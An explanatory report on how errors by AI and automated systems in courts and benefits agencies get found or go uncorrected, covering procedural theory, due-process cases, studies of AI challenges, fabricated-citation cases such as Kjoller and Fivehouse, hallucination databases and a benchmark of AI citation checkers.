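# AI errors in legal and benefits proceedings where the affected person cannot check them

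## How opponents find errors, and what it costs them

Courts and government agencies now handle a lot of material produced by software, and some of it is wrong. Lawyers draft filings with chatbots, police run photographs through facial recognition programs, and benefits agencies use automated systems to decide who gets money and who must pay it back. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article on how courts and the public can oversee such agencies.

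Since long before computers, legal systems have often relied on an opponent to find wrong evidence and wrong decisions. Opposing counsel looks up the cases in a brief, a defence expert repeats the laboratory test, or a claimant appeals the refusal of a benefit. An opponent is a party with a reason to look for errors, and this system works only if that party also has the means to do so. The affected person, who bears the consequences of the decision, filing or piece of evidence, nearly always has a reason to look. But many affected people have no lawyer, no expert and no access to the records, or learn of the problem when the deadline has almost passed.

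### Umpires and investigators

In adversarial procedure, the usual form in the United States, England and other common-law countries, the parties are responsible for finding errors. Each side finds its own facts and law, and a neutral judge chooses between the two cases. A good argument for this is that the person who stands to lose money or liberty has the strongest motive to find the flaw, and often knows things that no official knows, such as whether she paid the rent in March. A judge who has not investigated also has no theory of the case to defend. But a false statement that nobody disputes will usually stand.

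The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), called such courts passive. They act only when a claimant brings a case, which favours people with the information and money to start one. The judge then acts as umpire, and each party must gather and present its proof as if both had the same resources and skill. Courts can also be more passive towards one side than the other. Galanter cites a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court, where judges ordinarily did not question a landlord's claims against an unrepresented tenant or explain the available defences, yet often asked tenants for rent receipts. Clerks also helped landlords fill in their forms.

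Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge or official must investigate regardless of what the parties present. Lawyers associate it with the civil-law systems of continental Europe, but common-law countries also use it in some proceedings. In US Social Security disability hearings, for instance, the agency sends no lawyer and the judge has to develop the case. An official who looks hard enough can find an error that the affected person never noticed, but one with a full docket may not look that hard, because the official has less at stake than the claimant. Galanter described the courts typical of common-law systems as relatively passive, but declined to infer that civil-law courts ordinarily behave differently in practice.

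### Five steps and a price

Suppose a benefits agency's software matches a woman to the wrong wage records and the agency demands $400 from her. To get the decision reversed, she must first learn of it, which she will not do if the letter went to an old address. She must then get the records behind it and understand them well enough to see which figure is wrong. Next she must take her case to a body that can change the decision, within the time limit. She must also pay fees, take time off work, and perhaps pay a lawyer.

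If each step has some chance of success, the chance of a correction is the product of the five:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The numbers here are invented. With a 0.9 chance at each of the five steps, P is about 0.59, so even a fairly capable person in a fairly decent system fails to correct about four errors in ten. With a 0.5 chance at each step, P is about 0.03. Raising one of those five chances from 0.5 to certainty only doubles P, to about 0.06. One very bad step can also ruin a good system, since four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a P of about 0.07.

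The last step, paying, depends on a comparison. A person who thinks only about money will contest if

chance of winning × sum at stake > cost of contesting

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman has a 0.7 chance of winning back her $400 and that trying would cost her $300 in lost wages and travel. The left side comes to $280, so she pays the demand. If the same fault produced 10,000 such demands, the agency would collect $4 million that nobody owed and might not receive one appeal. If the same fault produced demands for $4,000 each, the left side would be $2,800 and many people would appeal.

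The model is crude, most obviously because it treats the steps as independent. Someone who cannot read the letter probably cannot read the records either, and a good lawyer improves the chances at every step. If half the affected people have a 0.9 chance at each step and half have 0.1, the average at each step is still 0.5, but about 30% of errors get corrected instead of 3%, and practically all of those corrections go to the first half. An average correction rate can therefore look tolerable while almost none of one group's errors are corrected. The inequality is also incomplete, because liberty has no price in dollars, people misjudge their chances, and many give up out of fear or exhaustion. Some errors can be corrected without a challenge from the person affected, since an agency may find its own mistake or one person's successful case may fix the system for everyone.

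AI might also make some of the steps cheaper. Caputo argues that nobody can meaningfully contest government action they cannot understand, and that general-purpose AI could let outsiders question large and technical records for much less than human experts charge. The argument is more about oversight by courts, Congress and the public than about individual claimants. For a claimant, it would apply mainly to the third step, and AI would help little if the claimant could not obtain the record.

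### Repeat players

Galanter's main argument concerns what the opposing side does. He divides litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. A spouse in a divorce, an injured motorist and a person accused of a crime are one-shotters. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players. Welfare clients fall somewhere between the two, since each month's payment may lead to another dispute, but few have the resources for more than one attempt.

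Some of the repeat player's advantages are economies of scale. It has experience and specialists on hand, and it spends little to start each new case. It also writes the form contract and keeps the records, so it has shaped the evidence before any dispute begins. Its staff know the court's staff. It can aim for the best average result over hundreds of cases and absorb an occasional heavy loss, while a one-shotter with a lot at stake in a single case will sensibly avoid the worst outcome, often by settling for less.

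The repeat player's advantage that bears most on automated errors is that it can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable precedent. It does this because it cares about the rule a case leaves behind as well as the money. The one-shotter will never be back in court, so is glad to take the settlement. Galanter points to figures on the US government, which took about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. An agency using the same strategy would refund the one claimant who proved the software's mistake and go on using the program on everybody else, without a judge ever ruling on it.

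Lawyers reduce this gap but don't close it. Galanter notes that parties with lawyers do better, and that a specialist who represents one-shotters is also a kind of repeat player. But under professional ethics, that specialist can't sacrifice one client's case to benefit the next, while a company may do this with its own cases. Because fees are small, these specialists also tend to process clients in bulk. Some claims never reach a lawyer because enforcing them would cost more than they could return. Galanter's example is a shopper who is sold less than the weight they paid for.

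Galanter himself called the essay speculative. A later commentary, *A Classic at 25* (1999), argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters to litigation, and that after 25 years it was still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead there at all. This is a fair criticism about who wins in court. It doesn't affect the point about short weight, because that shopper never goes to court and so doesn't appear in any study of who wins.

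### When the state must supply a safeguard

If contesting a decision costs a person too much, the state could bear some of the cost by holding a hearing before it acts or by paying for a lawyer. In the United States, constitutional due process sets the minimum the state must provide, and the Supreme Court set out the test for determining that minimum in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. He disputed this by letter, but the agency stood by its finding and the payments stopped. Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and then an oral hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that the hearing should come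 before payments stop. Two lower courts agreed with him, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which had given welfare recipients such a hearing.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Courts, it held, must weigh

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
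- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge resembles the claimant's inequality seen from the state's side, although the Court gave no formula and said that financial cost alone is not decisive. On each point, Eldridge had a weaker case than a welfare recipient for a hearing before his benefits stopped. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and he would get full back pay if he won. The decision rested mostly on written reports by doctors who had examined him, so the majority thought an oral hearing would add little. The litigants cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, which the Court treated as relevant but not controlling. In any case, the reversal rate among people who appeal is not the error rate of all decisions.

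The analysis is weakest on the first factor. By the majority's own account, more than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing, and back pay does not undo what happened to the Eldridge family in that time. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that a lender had reportedly foreclosed on their home, creditors had repossessed the furniture, and the parents and children had slept in one bed.

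The second *Mathews* factor is also hard to apply to automated determinations, meaning decisions that software issues with little or no human review. The Court wrote that due process rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The majority trusted the written file because a physician vouched for it. When the fault is in the software that builds the file, the file can't be used to check for that fault, and one bad rule can make the error general. On a straightforward reading, the *Mathews* test would then favour more safeguards, but a court can only weigh a fault that someone has found and brought to its attention.

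A lawyer is the most expensive safeguard, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) shows the extent to which cheaper safeguards may replace one. Michael Turner owed $5,728.76 in child support. A court may jail a parent for civil contempt to force payment, but only if the parent is able to pay. Neither Turner nor Rebecca Rogers, the child's mother, had a lawyer at the hearing. When the judge asked Turner whether he had anything to say, he spoke about drug use, a broken back and an application for disability benefits. The judge asked no follow-up question, found him in wilful contempt and sentenced him to twelve months in jail. The printed order had a line for recording whether Turner could pay, which the judge left blank.

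Neither the two unrepresented parties nor the judge raised Turner's ability to pay at the hearing, although the sentence depended on it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this violated due process, but that Turner had no automatic right to a lawyer. Four substitutes for a lawyer could together reduce the risk of a mistake: notice that ability to pay is the critical issue, a form that collects the relevant financial facts, a chance to respond to questions about them at the hearing, and an express finding by the court on ability to pay. Requiring that finding shifts some of the work from the party to the judge, who must decide the issue even if nobody raises it.

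The Court relied on the particular setting, in which ability to pay is often fairly simple to determine. It also reasoned that giving Turner a lawyer when Rogers had none could have slowed payments to a family in need and made the proceedings less fair overall. The ruling leaves open what due process requires when the parent owes the money to the state, which is likely to have a lawyer, or when a case is unusually complex. Many disputes over automated debts have one or both of those features. Turner also knew his own finances and needed only somebody to ask about them, while a person facing a miscalculated debt may not know which question would expose the error.

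Justice Thomas objected in dissent that neither party had argued for the safeguards and that the majority had considered them solely because the federal government, appearing as a friend of the court, invited it to. Under this strict form of the adversarial principle, a court should leave alone an error that the parties did not raise.

### Where challenges to AI systems fail

The five steps above are an aid to thinking. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) classifies the ways challenges to algorithmic decisions fail and collects legal cases.

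| Failure | What happens to the person | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Gets no reason for the decision | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | Gets a reason but cannot check it | Access to evidence, including tests of the system |
| Evidence without forum | Can show the error but has nowhere to take it | Mandatory appeal routes |
| Forum without standards | Appeals to reviewers who have no clear criteria | Published standards and precedents |
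| Standards without remedies | Wins, and nothing changes | A duty to correct |

Stewart complains that law and research have concentrated on opacity. A loan applicant told she has "insufficient credit history" has an explanation, but she cannot verify the data, test whether a correction would change the result, or compare herself with other applicants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, a risk score, in sentencing, although the defendant could not examine how it weighed its inputs.

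The list covers the middle of the five-step model and adds two steps, since reaching a forum doesn't help if the forum has no standards or cannot order a remedy. With the same invented probability of 0.9 at each step, the chance of correction drops from 0.59 with five steps to 0.48 with seven. The table has no separate rows for cost and first notice of the decision, which may well be the hardest parts for a person without a lawyer.

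Stewart then coded 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 by whether the challengers got access to evidence. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least partial access, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Public and legislative pressure forced the change in that one case. Good explanations made no visible difference, as all four cases that combined a detailed explanation with no access to evidence failed. Access did not guarantee success either. Plaintiffs lost all six cases against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US statute that shields platforms from liability.

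The large gap between 93% and 9% should not be read as the effect of access. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and that plaintiffs with strong cases may win both the documents and the judgment. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general, so a well-made case was more likely to count as one with access. One researcher did all the coding, and the tables give different counts, 11 and 13, of resolved cases without access. Perhaps most importantly, the challenger in 85 of the 120 resolved cases was a government agency or a well-resourced public interest organisation, every one of these had access to evidence, and the data include very few people acting on their own.

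Stewart's proposed remedy would let an affected person submit altered inputs to the system up to 50 times and see whether the outcome changes. A rejected job applicant, for example, could change her graduation year and see whether her score changes. This would cost far less than a lawsuit and, at least in theory, would not require a lawyer. But the affected person, who has the least time to look for the error, would still have to find it.

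### Who contests, and what they get

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines who challenged AI systems in 43 disputes, from benefits formulas to data centres, using news reports, official statements and court documents. Affected individuals took part in 26 of the disputes. In 24 of those, an advocacy group, a union or professional body, or a regulator also contested the system. In the other two, individuals or groups of individuals acted alone.

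The institutions usually resisted. Some denied responsibility or played down the harm, others defended the system as accurate or objective, and several used tactics that made a particular step harder for opponents. Idaho blocked access to records by claiming that the formula behind its Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. Arkansas contested the forum, arguing that people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut must exhaust their administrative remedies before going to court, but it lost that argument. Roughly as Galanter's account would predict, Arkansas also made adjustments for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit or a change to the whole system, and abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and public outcry.

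Winning took time. The Idaho plaintiffs gave up attacking the formula's logic directly and argued that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won an order to replace the formula, but the state had still not fully complied by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. Results came quickly where the harm was plain, the responsible institution was obvious and an alternative was readily available. For example, the British government dropped its algorithm for A-level grades in 2020, the same year that dispute began. Of the 43 disputes in the study, 16 saw a system or practice abandoned, and seven saw individuals receive compensation or have their entitlements restored.

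These counts describe only the cases that Pi and colleagues collected and can't be used as rates. They chose well-documented cases for variety and stopped when new ones added nothing to their categories. A dispute had to attract publicity to be included, so a person who paid the $400 and said nothing could not appear. This requirement also favours people with organisations behind them, so people contesting alone may be far more common than two in 43.

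One of the two solo challenges, over the collection of customers' biometric data at a McDonald's drive-through, went on for two years without a result. In the other, an Air Canada passenger overpaid after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. He won compensation within about a year, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He had taken part in the faulty conversation himself, so it was probably easy for him to learn of the error, get the record and understand it.

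## Invented case law in court filings and who noticed it

A fabricated citation is a case, quotation or holding invented by an AI system and presented as real law in a filing. Court decisions are public, so a person who receives a brief containing one can, like the Air Canada passenger, check it without asking the other side for its records or software. But she first has to suspect an error. Then she has to find the decision, read it closely enough to see that the quoted words are missing, and tell the judge in time. This is routine work for a litigation lawyer, but somebody without legal training may not know that "637 F.3d 259" refers to a volume and a page.

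In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project. Three of the later disputes involved similar errors, but the people affected had very different resources.

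### Opponents with lawyers

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, a large litigation firm on the other side, found errors in the citations. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to the judge to apologise and admitted that the errors included AI "hallucinations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The apology came nine days after the motion, and adversarial procedure can hardly work better than that. A big firm can have a junior lawyer read every case its opponent cites, and a client in a large bankruptcy can usually pay for that.

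Kyle Kjoller was in jail without bail in Nevada County, California, on firearms charges. In August 2025 the county public defender and the national non-profit Civil Rights Corps petitioned the state Court of Appeal for habeas corpus, asking it to rule his detention unlawful. The District Attorney's office answered with a brief citing eight cases. Three did not exist, three more did not support the point the office cited them for, and the table of authorities listed another invented case. These counts come from Kjoller's lawyers, as quoted in the *Letter of Amici Curiae in Support of Petition for Review* (2025), which the law firm Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel wrote for scholars who wanted the courts to investigate.

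The prosecutors at first told the Court of Appeal that "the errored citations belong to real cases", according to *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026) on At the Lectern, a blog about the California Supreme Court. The chief deputy wrote to the defence that lawyers in Nevada County "refrain from exploiting inadvertent errors". In November 2025 the District Attorney, Jesse Wilson, admitted that a prosecutor had used AI on a brief in a different case but insisted that the errors in the Kjoller brief were human, according to Government Technology's *California Prosecutor Says AI Caused Errors in Criminal Case*.

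Kjoller's lawyers asked the Court of Appeal to investigate the false citations and impose sanctions. By then the court had given notice that it might grant the habeas petition without a full hearing, and the trial court had reversed itself and held a new bail hearing. The Court of Appeal therefore dismissed the petition as moot, and it also refused the request for sanctions. A lawyer with an ordinary caseload might well have stopped there, since the client had got his hearing. One person would have got relief without any ruling on the practice, which resembles the outcome Galanter described for repeat players.

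The defence kept looking and found serious citation errors in three more briefs from the same prosecutors' office, in three other cases (Civil Rights Corps, 2026). It took the matter to the California Supreme Court, which in January 2026 ordered the Court of Appeal to make the prosecutors explain why they should not face sanctions. In February the office conceded that it had committed sanctionable misconduct and that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, but argued that the court need do nothing more because the office had dealt with the problem internally. By August 2026, a year after the petition, no court had established where the invented cases came from. That month the Court of Appeal announced that it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

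Much of this account comes from Civil Rights Corps, which wants the office punished, but the prosecutors themselves made the concession. Kjoller was eventually convicted on the firearms charges, and the false citations concerned his liberty before trial, not his guilt. The office's internal audit is more worrying for other defendants. The office reviewed eighteen months of its own briefs and reported only minor citation problems, but according to Civil Rights Corps, it did not explain how it had searched or decided what counted as minor. A defendant whose case fell within those eighteen months would have to trust the audit or find a lawyer willing to reread the briefs.

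### A self-represented plaintiff with legal training

Derence Fivehouse, a retired military lawyer, represented himself when he sued the US Department of Defense over a change in the medication that TRICARE, the military health programme, would cover. In December 2025 he asked the court to add documents to the administrative record, the file that a judge normally relies on when reviewing an agency's decision. Rudy Renfer, an Assistant US Attorney, filed a brief opposing this. Fivehouse replied that the brief contained made-up quotations and misdescribed several decisions. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers compared the brief with the decisions and agreed. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) goes through the false passages one by one.

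In one of them, Renfer wrote that a federal appeals court had explained in *Ohio Valley* (2009) that "[m]ere allegations" about what an agency "must have considered" do not rebut the presumption that its record is complete. Neither phrase appears in that decision, which doesn't discuss the presumption. In another, Renfer quoted *Dow AgroSciences* (2011) as stating that the Administrative Procedure Act "does not provide for a broad right of discovery". The judge could not find the sentence in the opinion, which is about whether courts may review a document that one federal agency sent to another. Renfer also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

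The three decisions the judge examined all exist, so anyone who searched for the references online would have found real cases and might have been reassured. The invented sentences also sound like things a court would say. To expose them, Fivehouse had to read the opinions and notice that the sentences weren't there. Because of his training, his success is a poor guide to how an ordinary self-represented litigant would have fared.

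Renfer first told the court that the error was "clerical in nature" and that he had filed an unfinished draft by accident. He did not mention AI in that response or in the statement he read aloud at a hearing in March 2026. When the judge then took him through the false passages, he testified that he had saved another document over his draft on 22 December, panicked, and used AI to catch up. The judge did not find this account credible, because Renfer had filed on 23 December, a week before the deadline. Renfer's superiors had not found the errors themselves. The US Attorney told the court that his office recognised a problem when the judge ordered Renfer to respond to Fivehouse's allegations.

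The Justice Department reportedly fired Renfer the day after the hearing. Judge Numbers reasoned that losing the job would cost Renfer far more than the usual fines in such cases, and limited the sanction to a public reprimand. He acknowledged that the false citations had taken up Fivehouse's time, but awarded him nothing for it.

The judge also noted in a footnote that the legal contentions in Renfer's brief were valid. This complicates the question of harm, because a brief can give invented support for a correct statement of the law, and a judge who trusts it may still reach the right result. Fivehouse exposed serious misconduct, but this did not by itself show that he should have won his motion. In Kjoller's case, the prosecutors had used invented cases to defend a position that the trial court later abandoned. Someone has to read the cases to tell whether a false citation supports a correct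 or an incorrect statement of the law.

Judge Numbers closed by asking "what if it had not been detected?" He wrote that some judges lack the time to verify every citation and that not every client can pay a lawyer to study each case the other side cites.

### The duty to check an opponent's citations

Even clients who do pay may not get this service. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, out-of-state counsel drafted a filing with invented citations and local counsel signed it. The lawyers on the other side responded with a filing that also contained inventions, and their local counsel signed that one. Four sets of lawyers had a professional reason to check these filings, but it was the judge who found the problem on both sides. The judge then removed every lawyer from the case, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, a guide from a legal software company.

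Courts have begun to criticise lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications, and sometimes to make them or their clients bear a financial loss. The leading example is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in September 2025. The plaintiff's lawyer had used AI to "enhance" an appeal brief, and 21 of its 23 case quotations were fabricated. The judges discovered this themselves, fined the lawyer $10,000 and referred him to the state bar. The court also refused to award the opposing side its legal fees, because its lawyers had not raised the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court. In *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), legal AI consultant Joe Stephens concluded that checking an opponent's filings is now a way to protect against financial loss.

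The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit was milder in *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026), a challenge to the denial of an immigration waiver. The petitioner's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and included an invented quotation. Her lawyer denied using AI and said she had probably copied the passage from an old brief she could no longer find. The court criticised her, and added that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The federal government, the opponent in such cases, has plenty of lawyers and a strong interest in winning. It may have missed the invented cases because they appeared in the section on the standard of review, which lawyers often copy from one brief to the next.

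In one case, a man sued his former partner for shared custody of their dog, and the partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The man's own lawyer did not object, then drafted a proposed order that cited the cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it. On appeal, the man argued that a court should not base a decision on fictitious law. According to the ABA Journal article *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong but held in March 2026 that the man had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had written the order, so the error stood.

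None of these rulings creates a general legal duty to check an opponent's brief. Hoffee and Berman point out in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* that the federal rule holding lawyers responsible for what they sign doesn't cover papers signed by someone else, so sanctions against the opposing lawyer would be hard to justify unless that lawyer repeated the fake citation. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope".

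The practical objection to checking the other side's citations is cost. A lawyer will read any case that matters to the dispute, but many citations support uncontroversial side points, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, observes that there has usually been little reason to track those down. Checking forty citations at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and the client normally pays. Courts can shift that cost to the side that caused it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) gives the example of a court that, in October 2025, ordered payment of a plaintiff's attorney's fees for dealing with the defence's false citations. But the lawyer has to find the errors first, and even then a court may be slow to act on them, as in *Kjoller*.

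The expectation does not directly help a person without a lawyer. It rests on the professional competence that courts demand of lawyers, so when only one side has a lawyer, it binds only the lawyer who filed the false citation, who already had a duty not to mislead the court. Many people also lack access to the tools that courts recommend. The Seventh Circuit remarked that checking is "easier now than ever" because a lawyer can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis, but both are commercial services. If a court treated a self-represented tenant's or debtor's silence as forfeiture, she would lose the point for failing to do something that trained lawyers regularly fail to do. The dog-custody ruling need not extend to self-represented people, since it relied partly on the fact that the lawyer had drafted the order.

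The expectation gives lawyers good reason to check a self-represented opponent's brief for cases invented by a chatbot, and to tell the judge about any they find. This makes courts more likely to hear about errors made by people without lawyers than about errors that harm them. The expectation may still help these people indirectly, if being caught by an opponent in one case makes a lawyer more careful in the next.

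### What the count of detected errors can show

Most statistics on invented case law come from a public database that the French researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In the United States, most cases involve people representing themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, about 60% involving self-represented litigants and 40% lawyers. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 self-represented litigants among 1,492 US entries, or 59%. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64 of 100 entries involve self-represented litigants, but Lee warns that such figures do not establish comparative rates of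 error.

The reason lies in how a case gets onto the list. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. He states that he does not track the wider universe of fake citations. For an error to appear there, somebody must notice it, and a judge must then discuss it in a decision that Charlotin or a helper comes across. Roughly,

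entries = filings with fabrications × chance that somebody notices × chance that a listed decision follows

The second term probably differs greatly between the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-represented litigants and lawyers each file 1,000 briefs with fabricated citations. The self-represented litigants all face lawyers, who notice the fabrication in 60% of the briefs, or 600. Half of the lawyers' briefs go to opposing lawyers, who notice at the same rate and find 300. The other half go to people without a lawyer, and they or the judge notice 20%, or 100. If every discovery leads to an entry, the list contains 600 cases from self-represented litigants and 400 from lawyers. This matches the observed 60–40 split, even though both groups filed the same number of briefs with fabricated citations. Under other assumptions, the same split could arise if either group had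 filed far more of them than the other.

Error rates also can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. The self-represented group has been growing as well. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. A bigger group will produce more entries even if its members become no more careless.

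Comparisons between lawyers need the same caution. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, took 114 US cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database in October 2025 and looked up the firms. She set aside another 160 cases involving self-represented litigants. Half the firms were solo practices, another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than a thousand. She attributes this pattern to overwork and a lack of support staff, which is plausible, but she does not claim to have measured error rates. Small firms also make up much of the profession, and large firms may be better at catching errors before filing or at settling a complaint before a judge writes about it.

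According to her analysis, the database's category for prosecutors had no United States entries up to early October 2025. Nevada County's prosecutors were filing briefs with invented citations at around that time. The empty category therefore did not show that prosecutors were careful, and this became clear only because Kjoller's lawyers persisted after the Court of Appeal had turned them down.

For this report, it would be more useful to know who noticed the errors. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often point out the fakes and judges sometimes discover them, but it gives no numbers. According to Vaquill, the database entries list the type of party, AI tool, outcome and penalty, with no field for who found the problem. Pfefferkorn read the court orders behind her 114 cases and found that some relied on opposing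 counsel's allegations and others on the court's own investigation, but she did not count how many there were of each. Someone could read the decisions and count who found the errors across the whole database, but that count would still leave out errors that neither an opponent nor a judge noticed.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert interviewed him. He attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is not very large, all things considered. Some of the latest fall may disappear as older decisions reach him. A Princeton experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the models have steadily improved. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight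 successive default models for free ChatGPT users. The rate of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The experiment did not include models from 2026, so both findings can be right. A falling count could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to see. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points that the client did not need to give up.

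Uncertain detection also weakens Judge Numbers's preferred remedy of punishing lawyers more severely. By Vaquill's count, the median fine among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure was $3,000. If a lawyer were certain to be fined that much for a fabrication, checking every brief would be worth the time. But if only one fabrication in twenty were discovered when the opponent had no lawyer (again an invented number), the expected fine would be $150, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Losing their reputation can hurt lawyers far more than a fine, as it did Renfer, but that also depends on somebody finding the error.

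### Citation checks by the court

The court could check the citations when the opponent can't. This would be a minor use of inquisitorial procedure, and less controversial than most such uses. In *Turner v. Rogers*, Justice Thomas objected to a court raising issues that neither party had argued. A judge who looks up a cited case introduces no new issue or evidence, and only confirms that the cited law is real. The check would also treat both sides alike, whether or not they had lawyers.

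Some appeals courts already catch invented citations themselves. In one New York case the judges noticed, while preparing for argument, that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. One of the judges asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the problem, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. But the judges in *Noland* complained of spending "excessive time" hunting for fabricated authority in an otherwise simple appeal, and a trial court in *Nuvola v. Wright*, in Minneapolis, protested that it should not be the "last line of defense" against fictional cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority, notes that the documented cases also include judges' own orders. In the dog-custody case, a trial judge signed an order containing two fake citations that the parties'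 lawyers had supplied.

Software could take over part of the work. Free Law Project offers a free tool that checks only whether a cited case exists. Users can look up one citation at a time on its CourtListener website, and developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A court clerk's office could, in principle, check every filing this way on the day it arrives. This would have flagged the nonexistent cases in the Kjoller brief, but not the three real cases that the prosecutors misdescribed or any of the three decisions at issue in *Fivehouse*. Hicks is clear that the tool cannot show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which still takes a careful read.

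Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can do that reading. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when briefs were unlikely to contain AI-written text, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements by AI models about what particular cases had decided, most of them wrong. They gave several AI systems access to legal databases and the web and asked them to find the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, found the most.

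| Type of error | Does looking up the citation expose it? | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | Over 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Yes, if the reader compares them | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | No | 52.8% |
| The quotation is not in the case | No | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | No | 83.2% |

These are good results, especially for altered quotations, where the researchers had changed only a word or two. They suggest that such a system would have had a fair chance of catching the errors in Renfer's brief. But many of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, as only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, got 76% of its flags right but found only 63% of the errors.

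In a real court the proportion of correct flags would be lower, because the test material contained far more errors than most briefs do. The dataset has about three sound citations for every bad one, which implies that Claude Code wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the sound ones. If 100 of every 10,000 citations in real filings were bad, the system would find about 63 of them and wrongly flag about 640 sound ones, so about one flag in eleven would be right. This estimate is rough because the systems flagged passages rather than whole citations, and real filings will contain a different mixture of errors. Better models should improve the figures, but a court that introduced such a check would still need a person to review the flags before it held anyone accountable for the citations.

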